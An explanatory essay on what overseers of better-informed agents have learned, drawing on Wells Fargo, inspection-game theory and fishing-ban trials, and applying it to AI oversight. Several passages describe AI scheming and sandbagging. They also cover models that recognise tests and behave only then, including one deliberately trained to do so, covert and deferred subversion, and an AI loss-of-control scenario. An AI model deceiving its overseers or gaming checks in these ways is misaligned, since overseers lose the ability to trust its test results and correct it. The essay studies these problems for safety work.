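# What human overseers have learned from checking better-informed agents, and what it means for AI

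## Why is it hard to check someone who knows more than you do?

Oversight means checking whether someone who acts for others, or under their rules, does what they should. Boards of directors check chief executives, bank examiners check banks, and weapons inspectors check states. The overseer does the checking, and the agent is the person, firm, state or AI model being checked. The agent nearly always knows more about its own work than the overseer does, and the overseer relies on the agent for much of its information.

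Independent directors, who sit on a company's board but hold no job there, spend far less time on the company than the chief executive they oversee. They put in more than 300 hours a year, up from under 250 a decade earlier, according to a National Association of Corporate Directors survey cited in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025). *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules* (Moore, 2018) describes a study of 27 chief executives, who worked 62.5 hours a week on average. With four weeks off, that comes to 3,000 hours a year, about ten times the director's total. Boards of listed US companies have around ten members, so a whole board works roughly as many hours as the chief executive alone, who also has the company's staff to draw on.

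### What the overseer cannot see

The directors of the US bank Wells Fargo knew less than its managers about misconduct by staff. Between 2002 and 2016 employees under pressure from sales targets opened millions of accounts and other products that customers had not authorised. In May 2015 the board's Risk Committee asked how many people the retail division had dismissed for this, and management reported 230 in its presentation. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that internal investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. A draft of the presentation had put the total at about 1% of the division's staff. That line was removed during a conference call, and none of the participants interviewed by the directors' lawyers could remember why. The directors learned the full number, about 5,300 over five years, from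 the bank's legal settlements in September 2016.

The chief executive, John Stumpf, was both an overseer and an agent. He supervised Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail division, and answered to the board, which he also chaired. He had told the drafting team to include the dismissal figures, and he relied on Tolstedt to supply them. An outside regulator with legal powers had the same problem. *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, 2023) describes a May 2015 memorandum for federal bank examiners that Tolstedt helped prepare and that left out the same statistics.

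Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal is whoever the agent acts for. Principals may check the agent themselves or, as shareholders do, leave the checking to an overseer. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) divided the problem into hidden action and hidden information.

With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does and can only partly infer it from the result, because other things affect the result too. For example, Wells Fargo tracked the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. Managers could see that share fall from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. But customers leave accounts empty for many reasons, so managers could not conclude from the decline that branch staff had opened accounts nobody wanted.

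With hidden information, the agent has observed something the principal has not, so the principal may see every action and still not know whether it was the right one. The dismissal figures were hidden information. In Arrow's own example, the managers of a factory in a planned economy know how much it could produce but don't tell the planners, who would set a harder target if they knew. People who test AI models worry about a similar problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

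### Better informed, or more capable?

An agent can be hard to check because it knows facts about its conduct or work that the overseer does not (an information advantage). It can also be hard to check because it reasons, plans or works better than the overseer, even when both have the same facts (a capability advantage).

A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the overseer the complete file. The Risk Committee's members would have understood the numbers 1,229 and 1,293 at once if somebody had shown them. A patient with a complete medical record would still struggle to evaluate the care. As Arrow observed, the relationship exists because the physician knows more, and the patient cannot judge whether the treatment was as diligent as it could have been. A second physician could make that judgment from the same record.

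Boards, regulators and inspectors usually have less information than the agents they oversee. If the agent also has more expertise, the overseer can often hire experts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes central banks as the model case. Few legislators could set interest rates, but with the help of staff economists they can tell whether inflation is on target, follow the governor's testimony and refuse to reappoint the governor. Rost calls a gap of this size "bounded".

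An information advantage can still be hard to remove, even when the overseer could understand the missing information. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a simple statistical model to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its developer treated the workings as a trade secret. Rost describes the case as opacity without incomprehensibility, because anyone competent could have followed the reasoning if they had been able to see it. The court could not compel disclosure, so it instead required that judges be warned about the tool's limits.

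Rost's larger claim is that an overseer's checks fail together when the gap between overseer and agent is no longer bounded. A legislature has three checks on a central bank. The bank publishes its reasoning, its governor answers questions, and the governor can lose the job. If the published reasoning is poor, the other two checks still work. But an overseer loses all three when the agent outclasses it in every relevant respect, because each depends on the overseer's ability to judge the agent's performance. This argument is theoretical and partly true by definition, since Rost calls a gap "radical" at the point where such mechanisms stop working. It is still useful as a reason to examine whether checks that look independent depend on the same judgement.

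AI models may have a different mix of advantages over their overseers. A developer can log everything a model writes and ask it the same question a thousand times, which no board can do with its chief executive, but the developer may still be unable to follow the work. Human cases in which the overseer lacked a fact are therefore a better guide to some AI problems than to others. Cases in which the overseer had the facts but could not make sense of them are rarer and more valuable.

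### Why a clean report can mean two things

A strategic agent changes its behaviour in response to how the overseer checks it. Faulty machines are also hard to check, but they don't change their behaviour when checked. A worn brake, for example, fails about as often on a test bench as on the road, provided the test resembles road conditions.

Computer security specialists have dealt with this difference for decades. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discussed the short exchanges of messages that computers on a network use to identify users and authenticate transactions. Researchers kept finding flaws in well-known designs years after publication, even though such an exchange may consist of only two to five messages. These exchanges are hard to get right because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will, so the designer is in effect programming a machine whose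 answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only from random errors.

Many employees in Wells Fargo's branches were strategic agents. The bank phoned customers to check the quality of its service, and some employees changed the phone numbers on customers' records. Management attributed 70% of the 230 dismissals it disclosed to such changes, most of them made to defeat the surveys. Stumpf found the good survey results reassuring. The false numbers may not have changed the average scores much. But once staff were choosing which customers the surveyors could reach, a good result could mean either that customers were satisfied or that the dissatisfied ones had not been reached.

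Invented figures show how badly this can mislead an overseer. Suppose that 100 agents in 1,000 break a rule, and that a check catches 80% of violators (its detection rate) and never accuses the innocent. It catches 80 violators and passes 920 agents, including 20 violators, who are false passes. An agent with a clean report now has about a 2% chance of being a violator, down from 10% before the check. The next year, violators learn to recognise the check and behave while it lasts, and the detection rate drops to 10%. Now 990 agents pass, and 90 of them are violators. A clean report is now almost useless, since it lowers the chance that an agent is a violator only from 10% to about 9%. But the pass rate has risen from 92% to 99%, and an overseer who does not know the detection rate will probably take that for progress.

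### Scheming, and why AI researchers study boards and inspectors

An AI model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes this more briefly as covertness combined with misalignment. Here, AI control means safety measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is scheming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "control" more broadly, for any ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way.

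A clean report is just as ambiguous when the agent being checked is an AI model. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that models can sometimes do this, so dangerous traits could go unnoticed until people use the model. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was saying that models can "often" do this, and it concluded that test results had become less trustworthy.

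*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares a model that follows the rules everywhere with one that follows them only when it detects signs of a test. It proves that if both produce the same distribution of answers under a given set of tests, no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. To show that the second kind of model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. It complied perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and diverged when the prompt conveyed the same purpose indirectly. Because the behaviour was trained in deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises without such training. A failed test still reveals a real fault, and a passed test is still evidence of how the model behaves under the tested conditions, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves elsewhere.

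Researchers have few confirmed schemers to study, and much of the evidence comes from controlled experiments. Human institutions offer a longer record of agents with something to hide, and in some cases the truth came out later and can be compared with what the overseer believed at the time. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the problem of getting an AI system to serve its users' values as a version of the principal-agent problem, and notes that practical research already borrows economic tools to design training and oversight. But remedies that work on people may not work on AI. Overseers of people rely heavily on the threat of dismissal, and Rost points out that replacing personnel has no analogue when the agent is not a person.

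### Four ways to judge a check

Whether an oversight move "worked" depends on which of four effects one looks at. Detection is finding violations that have occurred. Deterrence is preventing violations by making agents expect to be caught. Displacement is misconduct moving to a time, place or form that nobody checks. Actual harm is what customers, patients, citizens or others suffer. A move backfires if it results in more harm or leaves the overseer knowing less than a milder move, or no move at all, would have.

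Overseers can detect more misconduct without deterring it or reducing the harm it causes. At Wells Fargo, allegations of improper selling and the resulting dismissals rose fairly steadily from 2007 to the end of 2013. The bank was catching more people each year, but it kept the sales targets, and the improper selling continued, with little visible deterrence and growing harm.

Dismissals fell after 2013, from 1,327 in 2014 to 960 in 2015 by a later tally. Staff may have behaved better, or the bank may have caught fewer of them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, as of July 2014 the bank investigated at most 0.05% of the employees whose activity had raised a red flag. The share of new accounts with money in them rose above 95% by 2016, which suggests better behaviour. But employees were also known to use "simulated funding", moving customers' money into accounts the customers had never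 asked for, and those accounts could have looked legitimate.

The bank's search method also left room for displacement. To find employees who falsified telephone numbers, the retail division set a threshold of 50 changes in three months. An employee who made 49 would have escaped detection, and anyone who learned the threshold could have stayed below it, though there is no sign that employees did this. The chairman of the Risk Committee objected to the method when he heard of it.

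Finally, an overseer can miss harm by defining it too narrowly. Well into 2015, the bank's control departments believed that the practices did not harm customers, because they counted only financial losses such as fees and penalties, not the misuse of personal information. Prosecutors later included damaged credit ratings among the harms.

### What famous cases cannot show

The public knows about the Wells Fargo scandal because the *Los Angeles Times* published an article in December 2013, the city attorney sued in 2015 and regulators followed. Most famous cases of oversight are likewise failures that came to light. A board that asked a good question early and stopped a bad practice within a month probably left no investigation report, and neither did an executive whose omissions nobody noticed. The amount of undetected fraud can only be estimated indirectly. Even a large collection of scandals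 therefore cannot show how often oversight works.

Who wrote a case history also affects how far it can be trusted. The independent directors of Wells Fargo were judging their own board, so they had reason to favor the finding that management misled it. They did criticize the board, saying among other things that it should have demanded concrete plans and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, but her later plea agreement, which concerns withholding the same figures from the regulator, makes the central finding much more credible than the directors' word alone would.

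The same selection affects evidence about AI. *Scheming in the wild* gathers real-world incidents from publicly available information, so it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. It would leave out models that successfully concealed their conduct, as well as models that had nothing to conceal.

Individual cases are good evidence of how a check can fail. Overseers elsewhere can look for the same mechanisms, such as the deleted 1% and the altered telephone numbers. Finding out how often checks fail, or whether one kind works better than another, requires evidence from settings where someone chose whom to examine before knowing what they would find, such as random audits and field experiments.

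## Does theory say that a more capable agent defeats its overseer?

Since the early 1960s, game theorists have studied what happens when an inspector with limited resources checks someone who adapts to being checked. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work. By the time *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveyed the field, researchers had applied similar models to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

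In these models, a more capable agent does not necessarily defeat its overseer. When an agent gets better at hiding violations, oversight requires more resources, but it fails outright only if the detection rate falls below a level that depends on the size of the temptation and the penalty.

### The inspection game

An agent decides whether to break a rule, and an overseer, who cannot see that decision, chooses whether to inspect. If the agent has broken the rule, an inspection detects it with probability d, the detection rate. The agent gains b from an undetected violation and loses F if caught. The overseer loses c by inspecting, and loses L only if a violation goes undetected.

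Neither side can settle on one action. If the overseer never inspects, the agent breaks the rules, and inspecting becomes worthwhile. If the overseer always inspects, the agent complies, and inspecting becomes a waste of money. In the stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Both sides act at random here, each with a probability that makes the other's two options equally good.

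Suppose the overseer inspects with probability p. It then catches a violator with probability pd, so a violation is worth (1 − pd)b − pdF to the agent on average, which simplifies to b − pd(b + F). Complying is worth zero. The agent is indifferent between the two when

p = b / (d(b + F)).

Now suppose the agent violates with probability q. Skipping the inspection costs the overseer qL on average. Inspecting costs c, plus q(1 − d)L for the violations that the inspection misses. These are equal when

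q = c / (dL).

With invented values of b = 1, F = 9, c = 1 and L = 20, and inspections that catch every violation (d = 1), the overseer inspects with a probability of 10% and the agent violates with a probability of 5%. If inspections catch only half of violations (d = 0.5), both probabilities double, to 20% and 10%. The table applies the same values to 1,000 agents.

| Detection rate | Agents inspected | Violators | Violators caught | Overseer's cost per agent |
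|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 25% | 400 | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| 12.5% | 800 | 400 | 40 | 8 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 19.4 |

Deterrence stops working between the last two rows. Even an agent who knows it will be inspected has only a probability d of being caught, so it gains on average by violating whenever d is less than b/(b + F), which is 10% here. Below that detection rate, no inspection rate deters anyone. The overseer may still inspect to limit the damage, but this saves little, since having no oversight would cost 20 per agent. Below a detection rate of 5%, inspections cost more than they save.

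The table also shows why inspection results can be a misleading measure of oversight. In the first four rows, exactly 5% of inspections find a violation, because the overseer inspects more as the agents get better at hiding. The number of violators caught rises from 5 to 40, which looks like success, but the total number of violators rises from 50 to 400.

### Where capability enters

The formulas assume that both players reason perfectly and have no term for intelligence, so a more capable agent can change the outcome only by changing one of the other quantities. The most natural candidate is d. A clever agent may split a theft into transactions that each look innocent, or write a plausible explanation for each transaction.

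An information advantage also lowers d, even when the agent is no cleverer than its overseer. In 1997 the Munich city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus's model of fare evasion predicts that fines should just cover the cost, and inspections were about as frequent as the model recommends. Avenhaus suggests that the shortfall arose partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

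These two causes of a low d have the same effect in the game, but they need different remedies. Inspectors who were harder to recognise would catch more fare dodgers, but being harder to recognise would not help an overseer who cannot tell that a set of transactions adds up to theft.

A more capable agent might also gain more from breaking the rules, which would raise b. With b = 3 instead of 1, the overseer needs a detection rate of at least 25% to deter violations. A higher L, meaning more harm per violation, doesn't change the overseer's average loss as long as deterrence works. That loss stays at c/d because agents violate less often when the overseer has more reason to inspect. Once deterrence fails, the overseer bears nearly all of L. More harmful violations are therefore mainly a danger when the detection rate is below the threshold, and an overseer who is unsure of its detection rate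 may not know whether it is high enough.

False accusations also raise the minimum detection rate needed for deterrence. Avenhaus considers inspections that sometimes accuse an innocent party, which makes compliance less attractive. In the example above, if inspections wrongly accuse a quarter of compliant agents and each accusation lowers the agent's payoff by 4, the minimum detection rate doubles from 10% to 20%. An overseer who flags more behavior to catch a cleverer agent may therefore lose some of the deterrence it gains.

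### Larger fines and fewer inspections

Raising the fine, F, does not make a hard-to-catch agent violate less often, because F does not appear in the formula for q, the violation probability. If the fine rises from 9 to 99 and inspections are perfect, the inspection probability falls from 10% to 1% and the violation probability stays at 5%. The overseer responds to the heavier fine by inspecting less, so the agent's expected penalty is unchanged. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) call this the central paradox of law enforcement. The political scientist George Tsebelis had reached the same conclusion by 1990, in an article whose title begins "Penalty has no impact on crime".

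The title's claim is too strong, even within the model. In the last row of the table, where the detection rate is 8%, every agent violates. Raising the fine from 9 to 19 lowers the threshold to 5%, and violations fall to 62.5%. A larger fine can make deterrence possible where it was not, but beyond that point it mainly reduces the number of inspections needed.

People do not behave quite as the model predicts either. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people in Leipzig play a version of the game for money. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them and earned a reward for catching a thief. Theft gained 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. In theory, the heavier fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and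 left theft at 50%. Inspections fell less than predicted, and theft fell too.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that fines deter because people are imperfect strategists. Heavy penalties might therefore deter less as the players get better at the game, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use them on a more capable agent. But the paradox arises only if the overseer also adjusts its strategy. If the overseer kept inspecting at the old rate, a perfectly rational agent would respond to a larger fine by complying.

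*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 people that raised the inspectors' rewards instead. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also rose, which it does not predict. So people again responded to their own incentives more than a perfect strategist would.

How agents adapt also matters. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, each person occasionally copies someone who is doing better instead of calculating the best strategy. In a finite population, chance eventually leads everyone to behave the same way. Crime is more likely to die out if the fine is either heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and fines in between work worst. When inspectors are extremely scarce compared with citizens, the size of the fine stops mattering. These are simulations of a simple rule, so they are a poor basis for setting actual fines,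 but they show that the paradox depends on assuming perfect strategists.

### The value of a promise to inspect

The overseer does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance and the agent believes it. With perfect inspections and the original fine, the overseer could announce a rate of 11%. Violating would then lose money on average, so every agent would comply. This would cost the overseer 0.11 per agent instead of 1. At a detection rate of 50%, announcing a rate of 21% would also make every agent comply, and would cost 0.21 instead of 2. A larger fine helps here too, because it lowers the rate the overseer has to announce.

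Avenhaus analyses a related arms-control arrangement, which he calls inspector leadership. The inspector always verifies and announces how sensitive the procedure will be, accepting a certain rate of false alarms. In equilibrium the inspected state complies, but without the announcement it would sometimes cheat.

A promise to keep inspecting at a fixed rate is hard to keep, because once everybody complies, inspections find nothing and somebody will propose cutting them. An overseer that expects to stay in place for a long time has a reason to resist those cuts. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models a single forward-looking inspector facing a population of would-be criminals who think only about the short run. The inspector does as well as if it could bind itself to a fixed inspection rate.

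Commitment cannot deter violations if the overseer's detection rate, d, is below the threshold. It also makes that failure harder to notice, because successful deterrence produces only clean reports too. To distinguish failure from success, the overseer has to measure d separately, for instance by planting violations and counting how many the inspectors find.

### What the agent reports, and who really decides

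Overseers also rely on what agents tell them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects both. Economists call such messages cheap talk when sending them does not directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify them. In equilibrium the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

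Suppose a manager knows the size of a risk, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and wants the board to react as if it were 10 points lower. The board knows about this bias, so it cannot trust an exact figure. If it did, a manager facing a risk of 60 would report 50. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, the manager can credibly tell the board only whether the risk is above or below 70. The board then acts on the middle of the range, 85 or 35. A manager facing a risk of exactly 70 would like the board to act on 60, which is equally far from both. At higher risks the manager prefers 85 and at lower risks 35, so the manager has no reason to lie about which side of 70 the risk is on. With a bias of 25 points or more, the board would learn nothing from the report.

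In this example, information is lost because the manager's and the board's interests differ. A cleverer manager could not do any better, because the board knows the manager's bias and discounts the report correctly. Wells Fargo's directors had no such knowledge when management gave them the figure of 230 dismissals. An overseer who is unsure what an agent wants is worse off than the board in the example. This uncertainty is a third kind of ignorance, separate from missing facts about the agent's conduct and being unable to follow its work.

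An agent can also gain control without lying or breaking a rule. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A board may have the right to reject any proposal but approve them all because it does not know enough to object. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and directors who put in 300 hours a year are familiar with both.

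Taking that control back has a drawback that the inspection game leaves out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent with more real authority shows more initiative. If the overseer learns enough to overrule the agent every time, the agent may stop looking for good ideas.

### The dispute over smarter agents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued against a scenario put forward by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano feared that increasingly capable AI systems would pursue goals that are easy to measure at the expense of what people want, and that some would seek influence for themselves, until humans lost control. Hanson replied that economists' extensive work on agency problems "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic". Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, yet these agents typically extract only modest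 "agency rents", meaning what they earn beyond the least they would have accepted for the work.

Hanson gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs someone to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubted that choosing a more capable manager would leave the child worse off, and suspected the child would be better off. He thought that anyone who considers AI a radical exception should have to argue for that view.

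The claim comes with the condition "all else equal", and much of the disagreement depends on that condition. If the agent becomes smarter while d stays fixed, nothing changes in the inspection game. But if smarter agents are also better at hiding what they do, all else is not equal, and Hanson himself lists hidden information and hidden actions among the things that make agency harder. Modest rents are also less reassuring than they seem. In the first four rows of the table, the overseer's costs rise eightfold even though the average violator gains nothing over a compliant agent.

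Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered with real child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). He cited Edward V of England, whose "protector" deposed him and became Richard III, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, a ten-year-old whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. He also cited the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, although the emperor was 27 by then. Armstrong argued that economists study agents who operate under strong institutions, which punish the worst betrayals, and that agents sometimes take everything when they can get away with it.

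A commenter objected that a list of deposed child rulers is a heavily selected sample. Testing whether a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely would require comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones. Armstrong's post doesn't make that comparison, so his cases show that catastrophic agency failure happens, but not whether the ruler's youth contributed to it.

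They also illustrate a different failure from the one in the table. Richard took the throne openly, and no one was in a position to make him give it back. In the game, an agent who keeps b even when caught, and whom nobody can punish, violates at any detection rate. A capable agent might reach that position by escaping detection for long enough, but detection and enforcement are still separate problems.

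There is also surprisingly little theory about the case in dispute, where the principal reasons less well than the agent. An extensive search of the economic literature in 2020, which included asking several contract theorists, found only two papers on it. When economists model limited reasoning, they usually limit both sides equally or make the principal more capable, as when a firm exploits its customers' mistakes. Most models also assume that a court will enforce any contract the two sign and that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they leave out cases where the agent ruins the principal by doing something the principal never thought of.

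This weakens Hanson's inference considerably, because models that almost never vary the gap in reasoning cannot show that the gap is harmless. Hanson considered such objections generic, since any theory's assumptions might not hold. That is a fair warning against dismissing economics wholesale, but the assumption missing here, a gap in reasoning, is what the argument is about. Its absence does not vindicate Christiano either. A modeller can easily make the principal unaware of some actions, but the results then follow almost directly from what the modeller assumed about those actions.

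Hanson's intuition about the child monarch still holds in a limited form. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to hand a decision to someone with better judgement and different aims. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Always opening it earns her 2 on average. Before deciding for her, Bob learns one value that the box does not contain. If he shared her aims, his decisions would earn her about 2.33 on average. But half the time he gets 4 more than she does from opening the box, and half the time he gets 3 less. His decisions then earn her about 1.92, slightly less than she gets by always opening the box, so she should decide for herself.

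If Bob's bias is smaller, Alice should delegate, so a somewhat misaligned agent can be worth having for a particular kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to delegate every kind of decision requires nearly perfect alignment. They also consider an agent's "reach", the options open to it that the principal lacks. Greater reach can make even a misaligned agent worth hiring, or make the outcome much worse. Reach is closer to a capability advantage than Bob's advantage over Alice, which is only information.

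### Is scheming a principal-agent problem?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists already have the concepts to describe scheming AI models. They consider both people who delegate to a model and systems where one model hands out subtasks to others. In what AI researchers call covert subversion, a model acts against its principal now and hides it, which is a case of hidden action, or "moral hazard". In deferred subversion, a model behaves well to win trust and misuses it later, which is a case of hidden information about the agent's type, or "adverse selection".

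Covert subversion fits its label well, because an employee who shirks unseen and a model that secretly sabotages a task present the overseer with the same difficulty, and the inspection game applies to both. But Rauba and colleagues also claim that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring whenever an agent may have divergent goals, has private information and is aware of oversight. In the inspection game, an agent who meets all three conditions still does better by complying when the detection rate is 50% and the inspection probability is 25%, because the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The three conditions are therefore not sufficient, since whether scheming is rational also depends on b, F, p and d.

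Deferred subversion fits adverse selection less well. The textbook case of adverse selection is a used-car seller who knows whether the car is any good. The seller of a good car can prove it by offering a warranty, because a warranty costs him less than it would cost the seller of a bad car, who could not afford it. A safety test does not separate good models from bad ones in this way if a misaligned model can easily behave well until the test ends. Unlike a defective car, the model also still has to act later, so deferred subversion combines a hidden type with a hidden action. Rauba and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two is blurred because it is unclear what counts as a contract with an AI model. They suggest treating public deployment as the moment the contract is signed.

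Their remedies depend on incentives. In their example, a mine owner cannot see whether a worker is trying hard, and effort raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. With a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the owner expects a profit of $1,000. Paying $100 only when the worker finds gold raises the expected profit to about $1,433. To do the same with a model, an overseer would need to know what the model values and be able to grant or withhold it, and both are harder with a model than with a miner who works for wages.

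The paper also mixes the two kinds of advantage. Rauba and colleagues list separate prompts and unshared intermediate work among the sources of information asymmetry, and a supervisor could in principle obtain those. They then add that even a principal who could observe a model's internal states might be unable to infer what it intends. That principal would have the information but lack the capability to interpret it. Standard principal-agent models can't represent this capability gap because they assume perfectly rational principals.

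## What happens when the agent can foresee or recognise the check?

In the inspection game, the agent knows how often the overseer inspects but not whether an inspection will come today. Many real agents know more. Some can work out the inspector's timetable, and others cannot foresee an inspection but can tell when one has begun. These information advantages are modest, since any overseer could understand what the agent has noticed, but they can make a check nearly useless.

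### Inspectors who come every Tuesday

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Small boats bring in most of the catch at hundreds of scattered coastal villages, so the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, chose to inspect the market stalls that sell it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022, *Slippery Fish*) ran a randomised trial with the service in September 2015. It covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets on set days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 circuits. In 39 of these, they kept to a schedule that vendors could learn, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine. In the other 44, the researchers varied the day at random from week to week without changing the number of visits. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

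The researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers to find out what vendors did when no inspector was there. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers. The shoppers asked for hake even when a stall had none on display, and they made about 900 visits without knowing which markets the inspectors were targeting. The inspectors did not know about the study.

Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake by 19.2 percentage points, compared with markets that had no inspections. Predictable ones reduced it by 6.0 points, too little to distinguish from zero. If the two schedules worked equally well, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.036). The size of the benefit from unpredictable inspections is much less certain than its existence, since the margin of error around the 19.2-point estimate runs from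 about 1 point to 38.

This is consistent with the theoretical advice that an overseer should announce its inspection rate. Vendors who expect an inspection once a week, without knowing the day, have a reason to comply every day, but if they know that inspectors come on Tuesday, they have that reason only on Tuesdays.

The vendors seem to have used the timetable in this way. Under a fixed schedule, one of the markets on a vendor's round often had no inspections. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake there, and less likely to hide it, than in the market where inspectors had appeared. Some vendors did not open their stalls in the inspected market. The evidence for this displacement is weaker than for the main result, because Sernapesca chose which market on each round to visit and may have had reasons that also affected sales.

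If Sernapesca had relied on what its inspectors could see, it would have overestimated how much inspections reduced hake sales. Inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 points. When the researchers also counted fish that vendors had hidden or put on ice, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others laid it on ice and said it was from August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors rarely fined anyone for selling it. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake, and many vendors told the mystery shoppers that it was really fresh.

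### What an inspection teaches the agent

A vendor who receives a visit learns that inspectors are active, which discourages selling, but also learns where they don't look. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak built a model in which these two lessons have opposing effects on selling.

Suppose selling hake earns the vendor 1, the fine is 18, and the vendor believes an inspector will come with probability θ. Selling openly is worth 1 − 18θ on average, so the vendor stops once θ exceeds 1/18, or 5.6%. Now suppose the vendor has learned to hide the fish, at a cost of 0.1, well enough to escape the fine in 70% of inspections. Selling is then worth 1 − 0.1 − (0.3 × 18)θ, and the vendor stops only when θ exceeds 0.9/5.4, or 16.7%. In the inspection game's terms, the detection rate has fallen from 100% to 30%. To stop the sales, the overseer now has to make the vendor expect three times as many inspections.

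The vendor's estimate of θ rises with the share of days on which an inspector has come. A vendor might start with an estimate of 5%, as if inspectors had come on one of the past 20 days. If they then come on three of the next ten, the estimate rises to 4 in 30, or 13%. This is high enough to stop a vendor who can only sell openly, but not one who has mastered hiding.

Whether frequent inspections help depends on how quickly vendors learn to hide. In the simulations, vendors learn very little from the first five visits. Their chance of escaping a fine is still only 8% after the fifth, but it rises to 35% after the sixth and 62% after the seventh. Vendors receive the sixth visit after about 12 periods if inspectors come in half of all periods, and after about 20 if they come in 30%. Frequent inspections therefore deter more at first, but they do worse between roughly the 12th and the 24th period,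 when only the heavily inspected vendors have learned to hide. After that they deter more again, because everyone has learned to hide and vendors who expect more inspections sell less. So even in the model, holding back inspections only suits a short campaign, such as a one-month ban, because under a permanent rule the overseer eventually does better by inspecting more.

The trial gives only weak support to the idea that more inspections made things worse. Inspections reduced hake sales by 16.2 points on circuits with one visit a week and by 7.0 points on circuits with two, but a difference of that size would arise by chance 28% of the time. The 2019 version of *Slippery Fish* says without qualification that frequent monitoring "backfires". The 2022 introduction keeps the claim, although its results section reports no statistically distinguishable difference between the two frequencies. The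 weekly pattern does fit the learning model, since both frequencies had similar effects early in the month and sales then recovered more where inspectors came more often. But Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had not specified their tests of the model in advance, which left more room to find patterns that fit.

The evidence that vendors adapted is stronger. After the inspections began, no vendor hid or froze hake in markets that had no information campaign and were more than ten kilometres from any inspected market. In the inspected circuits, the practice spread week by week until nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit virtually all of them were.

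The police in the Indian state of Rajasthan also varied how often they checked, setting up roadside checkpoints to catch drunk drivers on one, two or three nights a week. Here more frequent checks worked better. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) found that where the checkpoints moved between roads, accidents at night fell further as checks became more frequent. A likely reason is that drivers had no trick like the "frozen" label, which Chilean vendors learned to use to get past the next inspector. Drivers who met a policeman with a breathalyser mostly learned to stay away. Some may have paid bribes, which the researchers could not observe directly, but it is somewhat reassuring that the share of those caught who paid a fine in court was similar whether checkpoints moved or stayed put.

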